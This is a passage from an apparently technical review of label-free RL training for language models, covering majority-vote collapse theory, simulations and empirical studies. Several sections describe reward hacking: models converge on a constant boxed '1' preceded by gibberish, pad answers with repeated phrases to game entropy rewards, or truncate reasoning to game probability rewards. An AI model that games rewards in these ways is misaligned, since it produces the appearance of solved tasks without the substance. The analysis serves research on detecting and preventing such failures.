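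$$F(z)=p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

where $p$ is the probability of answering +. Ding calls $F$ the drift. It peaks at about 0.096 when the leading answer has 79 percent of the probability, and it is negative if − is ahead.

Only problem $i$ contributes to changes in $u_i$, so that parameter gets one $N$th of the training signal. Every problem contributes to changes in $v$. Averaged over the randomness of sampling, the log-odds change at the rate

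$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

where $t$ counts updates, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average drift over all the problems. The first term is the problem's own sharpening, which slows down as $N$ grows. The second is the effect of the shared parameter, which doesn't depend on $N$.

Suppose half the problems lean toward + and half toward −, all with the same confidence. Their drifts cancel, so $v$ doesn't move. Now suppose chance differences in the votes move every problem 0.1 toward +. The table shows what happens next at two levels of confidence.

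| Log-odds of the leading answer | Drift of problems leaning + | Drift of problems leaning − | What happens to the shared shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (62 percent) | +0.067 | −0.047 | It grows |
| 2.0 (88 percent) | +0.076 | −0.084 | It shrinks |

At 62 percent confidence, the drift gets stronger as confidence rises. The shift raises the model's confidence on the + problems and lowers it on the − problems, so the + problems have the larger effect on $v$. At 88 percent, the drift weakens as confidence rises, so the − problems have the larger effect and pull $v$ back. A shared shift therefore grows only while confidence is below about 79 percent (log-odds of about 1.32), where the drift peaks.

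### The critical number of problems

Sharpening eventually raises every problem above 79 percent, after which the shared shift shrinks. The model collapses if, before then, the shift grows large enough to turn the − problems into + problems. With more training problems, each one sharpens more slowly, so the shift has more updates to grow.

To find how much it grows, Ding divides the growth rate of the shift by the speed at which the problems sharpen. By the time the problems leave the uncertain range, the shift has grown by a factor of $e^{\Lambda}$, with

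$$\Lambda=\lambda^2 N G,\qquad G=\ln\frac{F^\star}{F(a)}$$

where $a$ is the initial confidence and $F^\star$ is the peak drift. If the chance fluctuation that starts the process has size $\delta$, the model collapses once $\delta e^{\Lambda}$ is around 1. The critical number of problems is therefore

$$N_c\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G}$$

With a coupling of 0.1 and an initial confidence of 0.5, the drift starts at 0.0576 and peaks at 0.0962, so $G=\ln(0.0962/0.0576)\approx0.514$. The size of $\delta$ is hard to calculate, so Ding uses simulations to find the value of $\Lambda$ at which collapse begins, about 2.6. The critical number is then $2.6/(0.01\times0.514)$, or about 506 problems. A curve fitted to the simulated runs with these settings gives 536.

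That agreement is partly built in, because the value of 2.6 was set partly using these same simulations. It is more impressive that roughly the same value works across very different settings, with critical numbers from 60 to 8,740. It is not meaningful that 506 is close to the size at which He and colleagues saw collapse, because the coupling of 0.1 was chosen freely rather than measured from a language model.

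The theory can also explain collapse within a single pass over the data. When $N$ is far above the critical number, the problems barely sharpen while the shift grows, so the number of updates before collapse hardly depends on $N$. With Ding's default learning rate and the values above, the formula gives roughly 675 updates. This would fit He and colleagues' finding that sets of 512 to 16,384 problems all led to reward hacking within 600 steps. Comparing the step at which accuracy starts to fall in each of those runs would test this more closely, since the steps should be about the same.

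### Simulations

Ding tested the theory in simulations with real sampling, voting and small batches. The initial majority answer was right on 80 percent of the problems. Below the critical number of problems, accuracy stayed near 80 percent. Above it, accuracy fell to 50 percent while the majority-vote reward reached 0.999. Near the critical number, some runs with identical settings collapsed and others didn't. The outcome was usually clear within the first 100 of 300 passes.

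| What changes | Range | Critical number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Coupling | 0.035 to 0.28 | 5,750 to 60 |
| Initial confidence | 0.15 to 1.1 | 189 to 8,740 |
| Problems per batch | 8 to 128 | 355 to 765 |
| Votes per problem, with GRPO | 3 to 16 | 548 to 1,557 |

When every problem started above the 79 percent mark, none of the model's answers changed, even with 16,384 problems. When the model was uncertain about 30 percent of the problems and confident about the rest, runs collapsed, but only above about 14,700 problems. With Adam, an optimizer commonly used for language models, the critical number of problems was about nine times as high as with plain gradient descent at the same coupling.

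The result for votes seems to conflict with language-model experiments. When He and colleagues trained on DAPO, runs with 32 rollouts per problem collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 collapsed within 220, while runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for the whole pass. But He and colleagues changed only the number of rollouts, whereas Ding also adjusted the learning rate to keep the speed of sharpening similar. More votes make the leading answer win more reliably, which speeds up every part of the process. DAPO has 17,000 problems, probably far above any critical number, so the main effect of more votes there could be an earlier collapse. On the much smaller AMC set, Wang and colleagues found that going from 16 to 64 rollouts made accuracy steadier.

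Training on one problem can also help protect others from collapse. If making the model more confident on one problem also makes it more confident in its current answers to others, all the problems leave the uncertain range sooner. In the simulations, when the harmful coupling was 0.1, a protective coupling of 0.05 or more prevented collapse at every training set size up to 32,768 problems. A similar effect might explain why training on the easiest third of DAPO stayed stable, but higher initial confidence on easy problems could explain it equally well.

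### Tests on a small Transformer

Ding then trained a two-layer Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, without pretraining it on text. The model reads six digits and decides whether the first three have a larger sum than the last three. In each of 924 runs, Ding trained it briefly on true answers and then by majority vote, using between 16 and 2,048 problems. Ding counted a run as collapsed if more than three quarters of its training problems ended with the same answer.

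The ordinary network collapsed more often on larger sets of problems. For the version that started with 82 percent accuracy, no runs collapsed with 16 problems at the lowest sampling temperature, and all six collapsed with 512 or more. Raising the temperature, which makes the sampled answers less certain, also increased the number of collapses, as the theory predicts.

| Accuracy before majority-vote training | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 3 |
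|---|---|---|---|
| 82 percent | 29 of 42 | 34 of 42 | 37 of 42 |
| 89 percent | 17 of 42 | 35 of 42 | 38 of 42 |

He and colleagues saw the opposite with majority voting on DAPO, where training stayed stable longer at a temperature of 1.2 and became unstable sooner at 0.6 and 0.8. Their runs lasted one pass, compared with 100 for Ding's, so a higher temperature might delay collapse but still make it more likely in the end, though neither study tested this.

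Ding removed the shared direction by running the network on each input and on a copy with the two halves swapped, then subtracting the second output from the first. This cancels any shift that raises both outputs equally. None of the 168 runs with this design collapsed. Adding a shared bias back to the output made collapse possible again. The strength of the bias is measured here relative to the effect of an update on its own problem.

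| Strength of the added bias | Runs that collapsed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 168 |
| 0.3 | 132 of 168 |
| 1 | 167 of 168 |
| 3 | 168 of 168 |

The count of zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the design almost rules out the kind of collapse that Ding counted. Whenever the network answers + to an input, it must answer − to the swapped copy, so it can't give every input the same answer. Restoring the bias is a better test. A network that could answer correctly with or without the bias still ended up giving nearly every input the same answer, and did so more often as the bias grew stronger.

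Ding also tried to prevent collapse with a marginal-entropy bonus, which rewards the network for using + and − equally often across each batch. The theory predicts that a weight of 0.5 is always enough. Without the bonus, seven of eight runs collapsed. Two of eight collapsed with a weight of 0.25, and none of 24 collapsed with weights of 0.5 or more.

But accuracy still fell to about 50 percent. The network gave confident, balanced answers that followed some arbitrary rule, and no simple feature of the digits matched that rule more than 58 percent of the time. Measurements before training showed that, besides the direction that moves all answers the same way, the network had several others that shifted the answers to many problems at once but kept them balanced. When the bonus suppressed the first direction, another seems to have taken over. Checking whether a model gives the same answer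 to everything would therefore miss some collapses of this kind.

### What the theory doesn't yet predict

Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so nobody knows whether the shared coupling in one is strong enough to put the critical number between 128 and 512. Language models do sometimes collapse to a single answer. The SRT model ended up answering 1 to every DAPO problem, and *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5-3B model that, after 846 steps of majority-vote training, answered 0 to science questions regardless of their content. Neither case shows that a growing shared bias caused the collapse.

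The theory also made poor predictions for some of the small Transformers. The network that started with 89 percent accuracy was so confident at temperature 1 that its value of $G$ was 0.000. The theory therefore predicted that a shared shift would hardly grow, yet 17 of the 42 runs collapsed. Other shared directions or an uneven mix of initial answers in the smallest sets may be responsible, but Ding didn't separate these possible causes.

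In another test, Ding measured each network's couplings before training and used them to simulate what would happen. The simulations ranked runs well by risk, but they predicted that 46 percent of runs would collapse, and 71 percent did. They correctly predicted the more common outcome for 71 percent of the combinations of network, settings and set size, slightly below the 73 percent that always predicting collapse would have gotten right.

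One reason is that the couplings change during training. In one network, the protective coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 within the first pass. A measurement made before training can therefore make a run look safer than it is. The changes were much smaller in the ordinary networks, so they don't explain the 17 unexpected collapses.

The theory also covers only part of what happens in language models. Accuracy in the simulations starts at its peak and then either holds or falls, so they don't reproduce the early gains. They also don't cover failures on very small sets, such as Wang and colleagues' run on AIME 2025. Sharpening on each problem is enough to explain those failures.

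### Coupling between problems in labelled training

*When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a related effect in training with true answers. A problem often has several valid solution methods, but a small group of rollouts contains only some of them. Once the model is fairly confident, each update makes the correct methods in the group more likely and the missing ones less likely. Because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, the missing methods can also become less likely on related problems.

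In one demonstration, a tiny classifier was trained only on an input representing a Persian cat, with both "Cat" and "Persian" rewarded as correct labels. It settled on one of the two labels by chance, and its accuracy on a Siamese cat, which it never saw in training, fell. Accuracy fell faster when the two inputs were more alike and when each update used more samples.

Fan and colleagues also looked for coupling in a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B. They drew 1,000 random pairs of GSM8K questions, sampled eight responses to each question, and compared the responses' gradients. A response's gradient is the direction in which to change the parameters to raise its score. The inner products between gradients for different questions averaged 1,467 with a standard deviation of 364, so almost all were positive. Raising the score of a response to one question therefore tends to raise the scores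 of responses to another question chosen at random.

This is the closest anyone has come to measuring Ding's shared direction in a language model. But some of the alignment may have no effect on what the model writes, because raising the scores of all possible answers equally doesn't change their probabilities. Ding's theory depends on whether updates on different problems favor the same answer over its competitors. Testing this requires comparing gradients of the log-odds.

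The two theories also make different predictions. Fan and colleagues analyze how a single update on one problem affects another, so their result doesn't give a critical number of problems. The rewards in their analysis also stay fixed, so a right answer still earns a reward even after a shared bias has made it less common. Under majority voting, a right answer stops earning a reward once a wrong answer gets the most votes. This difference could explain why training on true answers kept improving on DAPO while SRT collapsed, even though both runs updated the same shared parameters.

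Wilson and colleagues found that errors from majority voting mostly cancel across problems. This is compatible with Ding's theory, in which the pushes on $v$ also cancel at first and a small imbalance then grows. Repeating the measurement throughout a long run, up to the collapse, would show whether the errors start to point in the same direction.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Ding thinks the most important next step is to measure uncertainty and coupling in a small pretrained language model, then check whether they predict the critical number of problems. This would test the theory, but it wouldn't rule out the other explanations. An experiment on the order of training could do more to rule them out.

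Training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 2,048 DAPO problems in two ways could test why small training sets stay stable. The first run would mix all the problems, as He and colleagues did when they saw reward hacking. The second would split them into 16 blocks of 128 and train on each block until the rollouts nearly always agreed before moving to the next. Ding's theory suggests that the second run should stay stable, because each block has fewer problems than the critical number. If small sets are safe only because training on them stops once the rollouts agree, the second run should eventually collapse, since every new block brings new disagreement. For a fair comparison, both runs would need the same number of groups whose rollouts disagree, not just the same number of steps.

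Testing for local overfitting requires a different measurement, the KL divergence on problems outside the training set. If training on 32 problems changes the model only locally, the divergence should rise on those 32 and stay close to zero on the others. He et al. could check this with their existing runs if they kept the trained models.

A further comparison could separate uncertainty from difficulty, which usually go together. It would train the model separately on two sets of 512 problems. The untrained model's majority answer would be right equally often on both sets, but its lead would be small in one and large in the other. Ding's theory predicts that the model is more likely to collapse on the set with small leads. If only the accuracy of the votes matters, the two runs should have the same outcome.

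## How models raise the reward without solving the problem

Under majority voting, the average reward reaches its maximum of 1 whenever all the rollouts agree. A model that answers 1 to every problem therefore earns the same reward as a model that solves every problem, and so does a model that settles on a different wrong answer for each problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that the objective rewards consistency whether or not the answers are correct, and that training is likely to produce a model that always gives the same answer if that is easier to learn than the mathematics.

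Their runs include a KL penalty, which should discourage such a large change, but its coefficient is only 0.001. Suppose the untrained model gives the answer 1 to a problem 1 percent of the time. Raising that to 100 percent requires a KL divergence of at least $\ln 100\approx4.6$, which lowers the reward by 0.0046. If the most common answer previously had a share of 0.40, always answering 1 raises the reward by 0.60.

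Once nearly all the rollouts answer 1, training makes a lone correct answer less likely, and GRPO penalizes it heavily. If 31 of 32 rollouts answer 1 and the other is correct, the correct one gets an advantage of −5.57. *JURY-RL* (2026), which proposes combining votes with proofs, shows that this penalty grows without limit as the share of rollouts that agree approaches 100%. In a group of $G$ rollouts, though, the penalty can't exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, and a model can collapse without a large penalty. Shafayat and colleagues' model collapsed under RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts from each rollout's reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a lone correct rollout gets only −1.

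### What the model wrote after it collapsed

Shafayat and colleagues show the model's responses to three problems before training and after 1,200 steps on DAPO. One problem asks how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, another asks for the value of $2^3-1^3+4^3-3^3+\dots+18^3-17^3$, and the third is about number bases. Before training, the model wrote relevant reasoning, though it wasn't always right. For example, it gave 4046 for the sum of cubes, when the correct answer is 3159. After training, all three responses contained a boxed 1, which is the wrong answer to every problem. In one response the boxed 1 followed the word "espionage", in another it appeared with "drained" and some stray words, and the third response was mostly slashes.

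The text before the answer is reportedly essentially random. Majority voting scores only the final answer, so nonsense before it does not lower the reward, but that does not explain why the model started producing it.

The reward jumped suddenly and accuracy began to fall during the first pass over DAPO, when every batch still consisted of problems the model hadn't trained on. Memorized answers can't make rollouts agree on new problems, so the model must have learned something that applied to all of them. Since accuracy fell, it wasn't a better way of solving them.

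A model could also settle on a constant answer while still writing plausible reasoning, and someone who read only the reasoning could easily miss the problem. *JURY-RL* warns that a model can maximize agreement by putting a frequent symbol in the answer box, which it can do even if the rest of the response makes sense. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports a milder mismatch between reasoning and answers, in which models whose training reward quickly levelled off reached correct answers through steps that didn't justify them.

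### Short and repetitive responses

Rewards based on token probabilities have different weaknesses. When He and colleagues compared five intrinsic rewards, they tuned the settings separately for each and tracked response length and entropy as well as accuracy.

Using sequence probability as the reward led the model to write very short answers. A 10-token response with a probability of 0.9 per token scores 0.35, while a 100-token response needs a probability of about 0.99 per token to match it. A response that skips the reasoning therefore usually scores higher than one that works through the problem.

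The two entropy rewards led to repetition. They average over tokens, so a response can score higher by adding tokens that the model finds easy to predict, such as a phrase it has already repeated several times. Suppose a response has 100 tokens of reasoning with an average entropy of 0.40, which gives a reward of −0.40. Now add 300 tokens of a repeated phrase with an entropy of 0.01 each. The average entropy becomes

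$$\frac{100\times0.40+300\times0.01}{400}\approx0.11$$

and the reward rises to −0.11. The padding has removed nearly three quarters of the penalty without changing the reasoning or the answer.

He et al. suggest that correcting for length, for example by using average log-probability, would probably reduce the bias toward short responses. But average log-probability is one of the two rewards that produced repetition in their comparison, so using it could replace short responses with repetitive ones.

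Majority voting and self-certainty declined more slowly. Majority voting depends only on final answers, so padding or shortening a response doesn't help unless it changes the answer. The slower decline of self-certainty is harder to explain, because self-certainty is also averaged over tokens and repeated text should raise it. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists both self-certainty and entropy as rewards that a model can raise by writing repetitive strings. He et al. suggest that self-certainty puts less pressure on the model because it only rewards distance from a uniform distribution. Their comparison lasted one pass, so repetition could still appear later.

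### Removing the wrong votes

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether wrong pseudo-labels cause collapse in *When Self-Belief Misleads*. They trained each model with GRPO in three ways: on true answers, on majority votes, and on majority votes with the wrong ones masked. In the masked runs, they compared each vote with the answer key and gave the problem zero weight if the vote was wrong.

The experiments used three Qwen3 base models and Phi4-mini-instruct, a small Microsoft model. The mathematics runs made two passes over the DAPO dataset. Separate runs made three passes over 4,500 knights-and-knaves puzzles. In these puzzles, some characters always tell the truth, others always lie, and the solver has to work out which are which. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six mathematics tests and on puzzles with three to eight characters.

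| Model | Mathematics: before | Majority vote | True answers | Puzzles: before | Majority vote | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.9 | 23.2 | 26.7 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.7 | 32.0 | 41.1 | 4.5 | 26.3 | 90.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 25.4 | 36.5 | 44.6 | 12.4 | 9.4 | 92.7 |
| Phi4-mini-instruct | 15.6 | 26.3 | 30.1 | 9.5 | 24.4 | 41.3 |

Wang, Lu and colleagues plot the masked runs but give no scores for them. On mathematics, accuracy under majority voting rose and then fell quickly, while the masked runs stayed stable. They report the same pattern for all four models and on the puzzles. The table doesn't show the falls in mathematics accuracy, probably because it gives each run's best checkpoint, the result they set out to maximize. Even so, majority voting left Qwen3-8B-Base worse at the puzzles than before training.

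A correct vote gives the same rewards as the true answer, so a masked run is ordinary training on true answers, limited to the problems where the model's vote is already right. Masked runs stayed stable, which shows that these collapses depended on the problems with wrong votes. For the Qwen3 models, the difficulty of those problems can't be the whole cause, because training on true answers included the same problems and stayed stable. The cause is less clear for Phi4-mini-instruct, because ordinary GRPO training without a KL penalty also tended to collapse on that model.

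Masking also leaves fewer problems in each update, which could slow a collapse. A run that masked the same number of problems at random would test this. Because masking uses the answer key at every step, its success doesn't show that a model could find its own wrong votes.

Wang, Lu and colleagues conclude that training keeps reinforcing the model's wrong beliefs until it collapses. But they also found that pseudo-label accuracy fell steadily before performance dropped sharply. If training only strengthened the answers that were ahead at the start, the same answers would keep winning and label accuracy would stay roughly level. The steady fall means that correct answers were losing votes they would have won earlier.

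### Reinforced errors and new exploits

A model can earn a higher reward for wrong answers in two ways. It can grow more confident in a wrong answer it already favored (a reinforced error), or it can find a new kind of output that earns reward on many problems regardless of the question (an exploit). Under majority voting, masking prevents both because both depend on wrong answers winning votes.

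Both also count as reward hacking. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) uses the term for the first, in a proposition that majority voting drives the probability of the most likely answer to 1 even if that answer is wrong. Sharpening explains this case completely, but it explains the exploits less well, and how well depends on the reward.

The short responses produced by rewarding sequence probability fit sharpening best. This reward favors the model's most probable responses, which can be very short even if the model rarely writes them. Repetition fits less well, because rewarding average confidence can favor responses that the untrained model would almost never write. A long, repetitive response can have high average confidence even if its total probability, the product of hundreds of token probabilities, is very low.

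The collapsed SRT model fits the convergence theorem of He and colleagues worst. According to the theorem, majority voting removes responses with losing answers but doesn't change the relative probabilities of those with the winning answer. A model that settled on the answer 1 should therefore still write the sort of reasoning that used to lead to 1. The collapsed model instead writes random words before its answer, a new pattern that the theorem doesn't predict.

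Several measurements can help tell the two cases apart.

| Measurement | Reinforced error | Exploit | Studies that made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final answer's share before training | High | Often low | He and colleagues, on selected problems |
| Final answers to different problems | Mostly different | The same, if the exploit is a constant answer | Shafayat and colleagues; Ding, in a small Transformer |
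| Response length and wording | Similar to before | Very short, repetitive or unrelated to the problem | He and colleagues; Shafayat and colleagues |
| Accuracy of the vote on new problems | Roughly level | Falls | Wang, Lu and colleagues, during training |
| Direction of the errors in the update | Differs between problems | Shared across problems | Wilson and colleagues, early in training |

Token entropy is not in the table because it can rise or fall. It falls when a model repeats itself, but it was very high in the collapsed SRT model. Shafayat and colleagues saw no such rise when they trained on the easiest third of DAPO, where the model didn't collapse.

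The clearest example of reinforced errors is He and colleagues' training run on 32 problems for which the model's most common answer was wrong. The model's answers to those problems became unanimously wrong, but it improved on other contests. Reinforced errors can therefore ruin accuracy on the training problems without causing a general collapse.

Wilson and colleagues show why the direction of reward errors matters more than their number. Using responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, they started with rewards based on the true answers and reversed up to 30 percent of them at random, which left the direction of the expected update unchanged. In theory, reversing a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the rewards at random multiplies the expected update by $1-2\varepsilon$, so at 30 percent it keeps 40 percent of its size. They then reversed the same fraction by a shared rule, choosing the longest correct responses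 and the shortest incorrect ones. The update no longer agreed with the true one, because the errors on every problem now pushed the model toward short responses.

An exploit produces errors of this second kind, since the same trick works on many problems. Wilson and colleagues looked for shared errors while training Qwen3-4B-Base by majority vote. At the start and after 10 and 20 steps, the errors were about as unrelated as errors from random rewards, so the model had not found an exploit by step 20. Step 20 is early, even with 256 problems per step, and taking the same measurement during a collapse would be much more informative.

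### Keeping the wrong labels but fixing them

Shafayat and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the two cases better than masking does. Before training, they sampled answers to each training problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and stored the most common one as the problem's label throughout training. Wrong labels stayed wrong, so the model could still grow more confident in its original errors. But answering 1 to everything would earn reward only on problems where the stored label was 1.

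Training with fixed labels was much more stable than SRT and reached similar accuracy, so the model's original errors weren't enough to cause collapse in this run. Together with the masking result, this suggests that collapse occurs only when wrong labels change along with the model, which lets a new wrong answer start to win votes. However, the two experiments used different models, and neither study ran both tests on the same model.

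This seems to contradict the run in which He and colleagues fixed the votes and accuracy still fell to zero. But that run also kept reusing old responses, which could have caused the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues instead generated new responses throughout and compared them with the stored answers.

It also isn't clear how new SRT's constant answer was. The number 1 is a common answer to mathematics problems, so the untrained model may have given it occasionally on many of them. Training could then have produced the exploit by amplifying this weak preference shared across problems, as in Ding's theory. One could test this by sampling the untrained model on the same DAPO problems and counting how often it answers 1.

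More selective masking could show which errors cause the collapse. One run would mask a wrong vote only if the same answer was also winning on many other problems in recent batches. Another would mask an equal number of wrong votes whose answers were specific to one problem. If exploits cause the collapse, the first run should stay stable and the second should still collapse.

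## How loss of diversity contributes to collapse

As a model becomes more confident, its outputs become less diverse, and several groups have proposed that this loss of diversity causes the later fall in accuracy. Whether they are right depends partly on the kind of diversity, because a model can lose one kind and keep another.

### Three kinds of diversity

Token entropy reflects the wording of a response. Answer variety is the range of final answers the model gives to one problem, and reasoning variety is the number of different methods it uses to reach them.

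A model's average token entropy can differ widely from the diversity of its methods and answers. Suppose a 500-token response contains only one real choice, between two equally likely methods, and the model is certain of every other token. Its average token entropy is 1/500, or 0.002 bits, which is close to zero even though half the responses use each method. The collapsed SRT model, by contrast, had very high token entropy but gave only one answer. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) reports that simply maximizing entropy in labelled training often makes a model write incoherent text, so high token entropy isn't necessarily useful.

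Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses is correct, can fall while pass@1 rises. Suppose a model answers problem A correctly in 60 percent of its responses. On problem B, it gives the right answer in 20 percent and one particular wrong answer in 50 percent. If training moves all the probability to the most common answer to each problem, average pass@1 rises from 40 to 50 percent, but average pass@2 falls from 60 to 50 percent because the model no longer ever solves problem B.

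| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer's share, problem A | 60 percent | 100 percent |
| Right answer's share, problem B | 20 percent | 0 |
| Average pass@1 | 40 percent | 50 percent |
| Average pass@16 | 99 percent | 50 percent |

In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with TTRL on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Pass@1 rose from 10.0 to 16.7 percent, while pass@16 fell from 32.4 to 16.7 percent. Pass@1 and pass@16 can be equal only if the model solves each problem either every time or never, so after training it always solved five of the problems and never solved the other 25.

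### The dispute over entropy

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025; a different group from the one behind EMPO) trained Qwen models on 7,500 mathematics problems with three confidence rewards: self-certainty, token-level entropy and average log-probability. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps, which at 128 problems per step is about a third of the first pass through the problems. It then declined, in some cases to below where it started. Qwen2.5-Math, however, kept improving.

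An analysis of one model, Qwen2.5-3B, sorted its answers to about 495 of the MATH-500 problems by whether they were right and whether they had the required format.

| Step | Right, correct format | Right, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The early gain came entirely from formatting, since the total number of right answers hardly changed. The later loss was real. (The published total for step 40 is 235, but that is the number of wrong answers; the two totals have been swapped. The fall is therefore about half as large as the paper states.)

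Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of transitional words such as "but", "wait" and "because", which mark a change of direction or a further reason. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) also finds that such words have higher entropy than other tokens. A reward for confidence makes them rarer. At first this helps, because the model stops rambling and reaches an answer within the length limit. Later, on this account, the model becomes overconfident and commits to its first idea.

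The word counts only partly support this explanation. Under self-certainty, the frequency of transitional words in Qwen3-1.7B's responses fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps, but half of that drop came in the first 20 steps, when accuracy was generally rising. In Qwen3-4B's responses, the frequency fell from 0.053 to 0.044 by step 20 and then stayed about level. Accuracy was only beginning to decline at that point, so the loss of transitional words can't easily explain the decline unless the damage takes time to appear. An experiment that kept these words frequent during training would be a better test.

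*No Free Lunch* also finds that confidence rewards barely improve instruction-tuned models, which start with lower entropy than base models. To test whether entropy is the reason, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues averaged the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions, then trained each mixture with self-certainty as the reward.

| Weight of the instruction-tuned model | Entropy before training | Gain from training |
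|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.812 | Large |
| 0.05 | 0.828 | Large |
| 0.10 | 0.709 | Large |
| 0.15 | 0.489 | Large |
| 0.20 | 0.436 | Little or none |
| 1 | 0.377 | Little or none |

The gains stop where entropy is lowest, as predicted. But mixing in the instruction-tuned model also improves formatting, and the early gain came from better formatting. A mixture that already formats its answers well has less to learn, regardless of its entropy.

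He et al. object that entropy doesn't predict which models stay stable. When they compared Qwen and Llama models trained by majority vote, the base models started with higher entropy than the fine-tuned ones but had less accurate rewards and collapsed sooner. If high entropy protected reasoning, the base models should have done better. He et al. conclude that falling entropy is a consequence of sharpening and doesn't determine the outcome.

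Their results are good evidence against using initial entropy to predict stability, but weaker evidence against the claim about transitional words, which concerns what happens to one model as its entropy falls. Fine-tuning changes much more than entropy, including how often the majority answer is right. The two groups also measured different things, and a base model can have more to gain from early training, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found, and still collapse sooner.

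### What labelled training shows about entropy

The idea that a model uses up its entropy comes from training on true answers. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a simple relation between token entropy $H$ and test performance $R$,

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the runs. Performance rises as entropy falls, and since entropy can't go below zero, performance can't rise above $b-a$. With $a=0.2$ and $b=0.7$, for example, accuracy is 16 percent at an entropy of 1, 37 percent at 0.5, and at most 50 percent.

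Their analysis also explains why entropy falls. The change in entropy after an update is approximately the negative of the covariance between a token's log-probability and the change in its score. Entropy therefore falls when training rewards tokens that are already likely and rises when it rewards rare ones. *Exploration vs Exploitation* gives the same rule for whole responses.

This rule suggests why majority voting should reduce diversity faster than training on true answers. When a correct answer is uncommon, training on true answers rewards it, which at first spreads probability across more answers. Majority voting lacks these corrective updates. He and colleagues did see entropy fall faster under majority voting than under training on true answers.

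The relation between entropy and performance describes only runs in which nobody intervenes to control entropy. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running Cui and colleagues' method in that training library, reports that restricting updates on a few tokens kept entropy more than ten times higher than the level where it settled in an ordinary run. The average score on seven mathematics tests also rose, from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7B model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32B model, so these runs don't fit the same curve as ordinary ones.

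Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested the trade-off more directly in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO with true answers and added an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy dropped below its starting level. Entropy fell sharply, recovered, and then stayed near that level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook a run without the bonus, so the model could improve without a lasting loss of entropy.

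Jin and colleagues also measured how closely entropy tracked test results during training. On the five mathematics tests, entropy correlated only weakly with average accuracy, with rank correlations from −0.15 to 0.42. On four of the five, it correlated more strongly with pass@64, at up to 0.59. This makes sense if entropy mainly reflects how varied the responses are, because variety matters more with 64 attempts than with one.

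They also found that, before training, the model gave its correct responses clearly higher probabilities than its incorrect ones. GRPO raised both and narrowed the gap, most of all in the runs that lost the most entropy. If the same happens in label-free training, a confidence reward based on token probabilities becomes a worse guide to correctness as training proceeds.

More recent work focuses less on total entropy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) finds that higher entropy is neither necessary nor sufficient for better results, and argues that the division of uncertainty between right and wrong responses and between different methods matters instead. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) applies a similar idea in a training rule that keeps variety among successful rollouts and removes it among failed ones. Both approaches require knowing which rollouts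 succeeded, which a majority vote can't determine on the problems where it matters most, because correct rollouts are in the minority there.

### When correct answers disappear

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) followed individual problems through TTRL training on three models and four mathematics benchmarks. On many problems that the model ended up getting wrong, the correct answer was common early in training and sometimes won the vote. Then a wrong answer took over, and the correct one rarely returned. The paper calls the early period, when the correct answer can still win, the extinction window.

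The clearest figures are for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, where 41.1 percent of responses were correct while the majority answers were still changing, but only 3.3 percent were correct once those answers had settled. These figures must cover only the problems at risk, since the model's overall accuracy after training was 52.1 percent. The term "extinction" is slightly too strong, because at 3.3 percent a correct answer would still appear about twice in 64 responses, although it would have almost no chance of winning the vote.

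Lin and colleagues detect the window without labels by tracking the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer has changed since the previous step. It rises while answers compete and falls as the model settles, before accuracy visibly drops. The window lasted for roughly the first third of training on MATH-500 and closed sooner on the harder AIME problems. But the flip rate also falls when a model settles on correct answers, so a falling rate doesn't show whether the answers are right.

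Lin and colleagues also compared how many problems models got worse at after TTRL with how many they learned to solve. Across two benchmarks and three models, 21.6 percent of problems were solvable before training but had worse results afterward, while 0.7 percent went from unsolvable to solved, a ratio of 31 to 1. For the Llama model on MATH-500, the figures were 53.8 and 0.2 percent.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the test scores. Accuracy on the Llama model's damaged problems fell by an average of 63 points, which alone should lower overall accuracy by about 34 points. No other group gained enough to offset this, yet the reported pass@1 rose from 43.9 to 52.1. The two measurements probably come from different checkpoints or different ways of sampling. The ratio is therefore a poor estimate of the harm TTRL does, although the disappearance of correct answers on some problems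 fits other studies' findings.

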